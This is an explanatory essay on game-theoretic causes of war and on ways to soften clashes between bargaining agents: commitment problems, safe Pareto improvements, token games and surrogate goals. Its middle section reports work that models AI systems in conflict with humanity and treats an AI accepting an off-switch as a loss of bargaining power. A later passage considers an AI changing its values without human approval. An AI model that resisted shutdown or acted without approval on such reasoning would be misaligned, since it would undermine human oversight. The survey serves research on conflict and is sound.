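Schelling called this danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose whoever strikes first has a 58 per cent chance of winning. A thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that B is determined to attack and a further 10 per cent chance that B will attack because it fears A. Neither risk alone reaches the 20 per cent threshold for striking first, but together they exceed it. B may be making the same calculation about A, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid.

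For advantages below 60 per cent, this is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers peace if it expects peace and prefers to attack if it expects an attack. Fearon thinks two parties in this position could easily reassure each other, and he notes Powell's 1989 argument that the spiral Schelling described does not occur between rational adversaries. But as the advantage grows, it takes a less convincing false alarm to start a war. A weak one might be enough at 58 per cent, though it would have to be very convincing at 52 per cent.

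Secure retaliation reduces the fear by removing the reason to strike quickly. If each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack and still do as much damage, neither side gains by striking first, as in the first row of the table. Waiting is then never worse than striking, however suspicious a side is, and it is better if there is any chance of peace. A side that feels safe is also less likely to strike out of fear, so its rival has less to fear too. This depends on each side believing that the other would retaliate.

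### When a costlier war is more likely

Secure retaliation with nuclear weapons also makes war far more destructive. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that this can make peace less secure. In their model, two players share a territory, and each can leave the division alone or commit itself to a larger claim. If both make claims, they fight with even odds. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the player that moved first may have an advantage. Neither knows how much the other would lose by making a claim, for example in reputation.

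The table shows a simple case in which each player starts with half of a territory worth 1. The first mover wins 60 per cent of fights, the cost of making a claim is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and both players care only about their average payoff.

| Cost of conflict to each player | Share a player keeps when it concedes | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.3% |
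| 0.4 | 0 | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.7% |

When conflict costs 0.1, a player that faces a claim expects 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3, from fighting, so it will concede all but 0.3. When conflict costs 0.4, it expects nothing from fighting and will concede everything. The gain from an unopposed claim therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes both players more tempted to make a claim, and they fight when both do. Above 0.4, there is nothing more to concede, so a further increase in cost only discourages claims.

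Baliga and Sjöström suggest this may explain why nuclear-armed states sometimes take bold risks, such as Khrushchev's support for revolutionary Cuba. The result concerns harm that both sides suffer in any conflict, unlike a punishment that falls mainly on the aggressor. A player that reduces its own losses from conflict concedes less, so claims against it become less attractive.

The cost of conflict also affects what kind of game the players are in. The game resembles chicken when the cost is high, but for players who dislike risk, it is closer to a stag hunt when the cost is low and moving first brings a large advantage. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that talking can restore trust in stag hunts, but that hostile messages from outsiders can set off a spiral of fear.

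They also considered a rising power that has caught up militarily but is still poorer than its rival. The rising power is always more aggressive than its rival, but it becomes less aggressive as it grows richer. If the risk of conflict increases as the gap closes, the established power must have become more aggressive. In Powell's model, the declining party also attacks, but it does so because its military strength is about to fall.

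### Humanity and AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies these ideas to AI systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He argues that the two sides would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win. They have never fought, scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, and biological weapons may not harm machines. He acknowledges that a war can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing about the likely outcome, but says they might analyse the same evidence differently and humans might be overconfident.

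Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. This is a plausible reason to expect a commitment problem. But Powell's condition depends on how fast the chance of winning a war changes, which measures of AI performance don't show directly.

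Some of the most obvious compromises would shift power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, and humans weaken theirs if they let the system improve itself even a little. The models of territory suggest that such deals are easier to reach when each step has only a small effect, but a working off-switch may shift a lot of power at once, as giving up a mountain pass would.

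Goldstein thinks fighting may be difficult to contain once it starts. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by observing obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there would be fewer limits that both sides could observe. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, giving AI systems territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. A cap resembles B's decision to hold back in the two-period example, and it works only if the weaker side can trust it to last.

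Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) use a simpler game in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Humanity and an AI system each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. Each cell of the table lists humanity's payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humanity ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and both attack. The result depends on the 5,000 that each side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. If an attacker also lost a valuable trading partner and gained only 2,500, the game would become a stag hunt, and each side would prefer peace as long as it thought the chance of the other side attacking was below one-third. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, which could make peace more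 valuable to both sides. But trade will not prevent an attack if one side expects that it will soon be able to take everything without trading.

### States racing to build advanced AI

States may face the same problem with each other before any AI system is powerful enough to fight a war itself. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the first state to develop superintelligence would probably gain such an advantage that no other country could hold it to earlier agreements. Its rivals might accept its success if it could bind itself to share the benefits and leave them alone, but otherwise they have a reason to attack before it succeeds.

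Suppose, in the two-period example, that B is certain to win any war after the first period. A then attacks whenever its present chance of winning is above 60 per cent. With ten later periods instead of one, a chance of about 11 per cent is enough, because peace would leave A with almost nothing after the first period. If war reduced each side's payoff by 3 instead of 0.1, this second threshold would rise to about 64 per cent. A long future therefore makes it worthwhile for A to attack even when it will probably lose, unless war is very destructive.

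*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, models the race between the United States and China. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the option of a preemptive strike. Each of these makes the rivalry less stable, even repetition, which can sustain cooperation in other games. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI systems escaping control or spreading to others.

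Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe mutual sabotage as a possible source of stability. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, since any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Even a credible threat would not solve Powell's problem if a state could hide its progress until it was too late to sabotage.

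Much depends on whether advanced AI would make nuclear retaliation less secure. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another despite advanced AI. If he is right, an attack to stop a rival's AI project would still risk devastating retaliation, and the rival would have more to fear from using its advantage.

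Scholars also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows how capable the other's systems are, so faster development could make the situation more stable. Powell's model suggests that faster development is more dangerous, because a fast shift in power leaves less time to compensate the declining side. Both could be right if speed shortens the period of uncertainty but makes the change in power more abrupt.

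Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence of how AI systems might behave, reporting that frontier language models reasoned in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. Such reasoning might help a model recognise a false alarm or find a settlement. But it would not remove a real incentive to strike first, because in the games above attacking can be the best choice even for an agent that reasons perfectly.

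### A cure that also makes threats possible

Binding commitments would solve the problem in the two-period example. If B could prove in the first period, for instance by opening its code to inspection, that it would leave A 0.4 in the second, A would have no reason to attack.

Fearon points out that a commitment by the declining side would also work. Suppose A binds itself to fight in the second period unless it gets 0.35. B would get 0.6 from that war, so it prefers to give A 0.35 and keep 0.65. A then expects 1.35 from peace, more than the 1.3 it would get by attacking in the first period.

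But A's commitment is a threat of the same kind as Alice's. War in the second period is worth only 0.2 to A, so if B offered 0.3, A would do worse by fighting as it had committed to do than by accepting. If B had already bound itself to offer no more than 0.25, they would fight a war that neither wanted. An agent that can make binding promises to prevent an attack can usually make binding threats as well. A system that enforced only promises would avoid this danger, but the agents would first have to agree on which commitments were promises and which were threats.

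## Agreements that make failed threats less costly

Agents may never agree on which commitments are promises and which are threats. Some researchers have therefore looked for agreements that would make a clash less destructive without settling who should have given way. Most of these agreements use conditional commitments between agents that can check one another's programs.

### What readable programs can settle

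In 2004, Tennenholtz described programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. These programs form a program equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by submitting a different program.

The same method can support many other outcomes. Suppose two agents can divide a resource worth 100, and each gets 10 if they fight. Agent 1 submits a program that takes 70 if it meets one particular partner program and fights anything else. Agent 2 submits that partner program, which accepts 30 from agent 1's program and also fights anything else. Neither agent gains by switching, because any other program would start a fight. Other pairs of programs could support an even split, or any other split that gives each agent more than 10.

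This is a version of the folk theorem that uses readable programs instead of repeated encounters. It shows which outcomes are possible but not which one will occur.

Agents with readable programs can still clash. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers, who meet only if both assistants name the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

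The first assistant could submit a stubborn program that always names slot 1. A flexible opponent would recognise this program and give way, which is worth 3 to the first assistant, but a stubborn opponent would name slot 2, and there would be no meeting. Always naming slot 2 is worth 1 against either opponent. The stubborn program is therefore the better choice if the first assistant thinks the chance that its opponent is flexible is more than one-third. If both assistants are this optimistic, both submit stubborn programs and their employers never meet.

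### Sharing secrets on conditions

Readable programs can do more to address private information, one of Fearon's causes of war. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting its rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover the weak point in its defences.

Suppose a country's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. A rival would gain 10 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 15 from an attack on the wrong one. It would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. If an inspection revealed the weak point, the rival could attack and gain 10 for certain. A strong country may therefore refuse to reveal its strength, and a rival that believes the country is probably weak will offer too little to prevent a war.

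In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each country reveals its secrets only to a country whose own commitment binds it to act as agreed. A country that submits any other commitment faces punishment and learns no secrets, because the punishment may not work on a country that knows the punisher's secrets.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, with such commitments, players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium as long as each gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it, including every such outcome that wastes nothing. They present the result as an upper limit on cooperation, since it assumes that players can prove what they disclose and can make commitments that depend on one another's. Like other folk theorems, it doesn't determine which of these outcomes players will reach.

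*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical for agents. It proposes instead that each agent announce only its next action, with the announcements becoming binding if everyone accepts them. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but two stubborn bargainers could still reject each other's announced actions.

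### Improving an outcome without predicting it

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. Under the formal definitions, some agents may do only as well as they would have without the change. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who send representatives to play a game and can't say how likely each outcome is.

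The lottery that Powell compared with war is an example. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that two parties disputing territory could tell their representatives to hold a lottery instead of fighting, with each side having the same chance of winning as in a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as an imperfect historical precedent.

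These methods reduce the harm of conflict without changing each party's chance of winning. A party with a 70 per cent chance of winning the war has the same chance in the lottery. The parties therefore don't need to agree on what is fair, and the stronger one keeps its advantage.

### Chicken on paper

Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyze a version of chicken in which the column driver has a third action, conceding. Conceding gives the row driver 8 and the column driver nothing, whatever the row driver does. The column driver would normally never concede, because swerving is worth at least 1. But conceding gives the two drivers a total of 8, and no other outcome gives them more than 6.

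The drivers can share this larger total by first playing a token game, in which the moves are only symbols. Each driver secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", and they reveal their choices at the same time. The words have consequences only because both drivers have committed to the actions and payments in the last column of the table. In the table, the row driver's choice and payoff come first.

| Written choices | Payoffs in chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the drivers then do |
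|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that both dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Column concedes and row pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Column concedes and row pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Column concedes and row pays 4 |

Each payoff v from the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. Halving a driver's payoffs and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles the driver prefers, so the strategic structure stays the same. If the other driver writes "dare" with probability p, the expected payoff is 5 − 7p for daring and 4 − p for swerving. These are equal at p = 1/6, as in ordinary chicken, but each driver's average payoff in this mixed equilibrium rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

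The agreement also suits drivers who expect different outcomes. A driver who is sure the other will swerve still expects a payoff of 5 after joining, whereas a coin toss would lower that expected payoff by 2. If both drivers are sure of this and neither swerves, each gets −2 under the agreement instead of −9.

The drivers can't simply agree that a clash on paper will do no harm, because each would then dare more often. If a clash gave each driver 0 instead of −2 and the other token payoffs stayed the same, each would dare with probability 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium, and clashes would happen in 1 case in 16 instead of 1 in 36. To keep the incentives the same, some clashes on paper have to end in a real crash.

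The argument assumes that agents ignore any action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions are reasonable for agents that care only about their payoffs. But a driver who finds −2 much less frightening than −9 might dare more often in the token game.

Some token games work without payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic claim. A token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so the payoff from a war rises from −10 to −4. An equal chance of war or joint control, which is worth 2 to each country, produces this −4. The paper's table gives −5.5 instead, which doesn't fit the formula.

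In token games, others can check afterwards whether the players kept their commitments, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. This is an important advantage over Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, in which people gave their representatives new goals and outsiders would have to look inside a representative's decision-making to confirm the change.

### How often such agreements exist

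Ordinary chicken, without the option to concede, has no safe improvement of this kind, even with payments. Three of its four outcomes already give the drivers the highest possible total of 6, so raising one driver's payoff in any of these outcomes would lower the other's. The payoffs 5, 3 and 1 must therefore stay as they are. If multiplying every payoff by one number and adding another leaves these three unchanged, it also leaves the −9 unchanged.

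Alice and Bob's threat game fails for the same reason. Their combined wealth is $20,000 unless a threat is carried out, and no payment between them can raise that total.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that two drivers in a game of chicken could still benefit by selling an outsider a security that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they swerve instead of crashing, which gives them 6 in total. They then pay the outsider 24 and make payments to each other so that each ends up with −9, as if they had crashed. If the outsider expects the mixed equilibrium, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. At this price, each driver gains about 0.33.

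For this scheme to work, the drivers must not bind themselves to daring before the sale, since that would raise the price. The outsider must not be able to influence their choices, and the price must stay secret until the drivers have chosen. The drivers also need enough wealth to pay 24.

To compare different types of agreement, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 games for two players, with three to nine actions each. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1.

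| Type of agreement | Games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| One fixed outcome | 7.5% |
| One fixed outcome, with payments | 10.1% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% |
| New goals for representatives, with payments | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

Token games with payments were by far the most widely useful. They could benefit both players in about 13 per cent of all games, but only one player in another 33 per cent. Chicken becomes a game where only one driver can benefit if the row driver gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while the other swerves. A token game can then raise the row driver's crash payoff to −6, but the column driver's stays at −9.

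Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so the percentages are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often agents could use them.

### Giving threats a harmless target

Alice and Bob can't benefit from payments alone, but Bob could give Alice something harmless to threaten. Baumann introduced this idea, called surrogate goals. An agent arranges to care about a substitute target, so that others threaten the substitute and leave what the agent originally valued unharmed.

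Suppose Bob puts a program in charge of dealing with Alice before she has made any threat. He designs it to treat deleting a worthless file as if it were as bad as losing his $10,000. Alice inspects the program and sees that it would yield to a threat against the file exactly as often as to a threat against the money. If deleting the file would cost her $490 and pressing her button would cost her $500, she prefers to threaten the file.

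| | Alice's wealth | Bob's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The program yields to either threat | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| The program refuses, and Alice presses her button | $9,500 | $0 |
| The program refuses, and Alice deletes the file | $9,510 | $10,000 |

Bob still pays $1,000 whenever the program yields. The benefit comes when it refuses, because Alice then destroys something that nobody else values. Threats become slightly more attractive to Alice because her cost is slightly lower, so the share of refusing targets needed to deter her rises from 66.7 to 67.1 per cent.

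The program must keep giving in to threats as often as before. If it refused every threat against the file, Alice would go back to threatening the money. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Bob doesn't have to change his other values, as long as he responds to both threats in the same way. If Alice doubts that he will, she could still be willing to threaten the file if it cost her much less than threatening the money.

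Her doubts would be reasonable, because once she has threatened the file, Bob himself has no reason to pay $1,000 to save it. So he must be unable to overrule the program, and she must be able to confirm this.

### Renegotiating after a clash

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's original demands but may accept a less harmful outcome if those demands clash with another agent's. The simplest version in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper works as follows:

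1. The program checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If it can't, the program follows its original policy.
2. If both can renegotiate, each works out what their original policies would do when they met.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the replacement. If not, they follow their original policies.

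Two stubborn meeting assistants could use such programs to settle on slot 3 when their demands clash. Each employer would then get a payoff of 1 instead of nothing. The assistants would still insist on their favourite slots at first, so either could get its way against a flexible opponent.

In a higher-stakes example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor system. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then struggle for control without using the device. They could instead agree to simulate a war and honour the result.

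### When each agent would want to join

An agreement that benefits everyone who joins may still leave an agent worse off if others treat it worse for being willing to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs don't end up renegotiating, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's original policy.

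Under this assumption, joining is never worse than staying out. If the other program won't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, the result is the same as before. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for both.

The example of the first meeting assistant shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose it thinks the other assistant has a 40 per cent chance of being flexible, a 30 per cent chance of being stubborn but willing to fall back on slot 3, and a 30 per cent chance of being stubborn with no fallback. A stubborn program without a fallback is worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average. Adding the fallback raises this to 1.5. But some flexible opponents might take the fallback as a sign of weakness, become stubborn and refuse to renegotiate. If a quarter of them do, the gain disappears, and if more do, the assistant loses by adding the fallback.

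A program could break the assumption even if its designer didn't intend it to. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, the flexible program yields only to the exact code for "always slot 1", so it wouldn't yield to a longer program that makes the same demand but can also renegotiate.

Agents might also have reasons to punish others for using these agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might fear being exploited if it used detailed information about others, and so consider only something crude, such as whether they use safe improvements at all. If it didn't use such agreements itself, it might then bargain harder against everyone who did.

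Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument, which is that an agreement may be better than the particular policies the parties started with without being better than every alternative. Adding a surrogate goal to Bob's program could leave him better off, but he might do better still with a program that visibly refused every threat.

### Disagreement over which improvement to use

Agents may all want a safe improvement but disagree about which one. After their clash, the first assistant could propose slot 1 as the replacement and the second could propose slot 2. Either slot would be better for both employers than no meeting, but because the proposals don't match, the employers still don't meet.

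Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied random games in which both players could gain from a token game with payments but preferred different token games. When one player got its favourite, the other received on average only 9 per cent of its maximum possible gain. The Nash bargaining solution would have given each player about 62 per cent, but the players would first have to agree to use it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each player's program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other's program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule chooses an outcome from the overlap. Each player can then safely add a fallback that gives each of them what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

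In the meeting example, slots 1 and 2 are the efficient outcomes, and the least either employer gets from them is 1. Slot 3 also gives each employer 1. The first assistant can safely accept slot 3 as a fallback, because the second gains nothing by rejecting slot 1 in the hope of getting slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those for joining, a player whose program doesn't guarantee this minimum can add the fallback without expecting to lose by it. They also show that players don't always have a reason to agree to anything better.

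The guaranteed minimum can be very low. If two agents can divide a resource worth 100 in any proportion, each agent's least preferred efficient outcome is to get nothing. The fallback then protects them only from losses worse than complete surrender. If a clash would destroy the resource and also do 50 of damage to each agent, the fallback spares them that damage, but it guarantees no improvement over a clash that would destroy only the resource.

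### Higher demands when conflict is cheaper

Making conflict less damaging can also encourage threats, as it did when Alice expected Bob to settle with her after the harm. Suppose $1,000 is the only sum she can demand. Counting only wealth, two outcomes waste nothing, Alice leaving Bob alone and Bob paying. Alice does worse in the first, where she has $10,000, and Bob does worse in the second, where he has $9,000. The fallback would therefore leave them with these amounts after a failed threat. For example, Bob could destroy $1,000 of his own money while Alice left her button alone.

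Both do better with the fallback than if she executed the threat. But a failed threat no longer costs Alice anything, so she has a reason to threaten even if only one target in a hundred would yield. If Bob always refuses, and Alice threatened him by mistake in one encounter out of twenty before the fallback, failed threats cost him an average of $500 per encounter. The fallback cuts the cost of each failed threat to a tenth, from $10,000 to $1,000, so he benefits only if threats become less than ten times as common. If she threatens him every time, he loses $1,000 per encounter.

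Bob should therefore accept the fallback only if it doesn't lead Alice to make more threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two definitions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other had not joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other would not join.

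An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. Suppose it expects others to join, so it decides to demand 60 per cent and makes that demand whether or not they join. If it had known they would stay out, it would have demanded only 50 per cent. The Center has not settled whether agents need to meet the stricter condition.

Either condition may be hard to verify, because Bob has to know what Alice would have done in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume in their model that programs can check this exactly. Surrogate goals might be easier to verify if it were enough to confirm that an agent had adopted the new goal and handed over its decisions, but this too is an open question.

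Other parts of the theory also need work. One of DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs offers its fallback even to agents that bargain harder because of it. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but hasn't formally confirmed it. The published results also assume that agents commit independently, without one moving first. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on this assumption, but it wants to check more carefully.

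### Commitments that rule the agreement out

Agents in a commitment race may bind themselves before they have considered any of these methods. An agent that has locked in a demand for 60 per cent, with no exception for renegotiation, can't add one later. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without special encouragement, but it doesn't consider this close to certain. Early systems or their developers could remove the option by mistake.

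The order of decisions may be especially important for surrogate goals. If Bob's program adopts its new goal before deciding what to demand, it has a reason to avoid demands that could provoke a threat against the file. If Bob fixes the demands first, he has a reason to ask for more, because he knows that later threats will target a file he doesn't care about. Other agents may foresee this and threaten his money rather than the file.

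A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt such a goal. An exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached would solve this problem. The Center thinks the exception would add little risk, though the AI would have to judge correctly that the new goal was a surrogate goal and that no human could be reached.

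Better reasoning by AI systems might prevent some of these mistakes. In its 2026 agenda, the Center reports informally that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even when given substantial background material. It gives no test results, but plans to build evaluations for clear errors, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives. It is unsure how much it could learn about future systems from such evidence.
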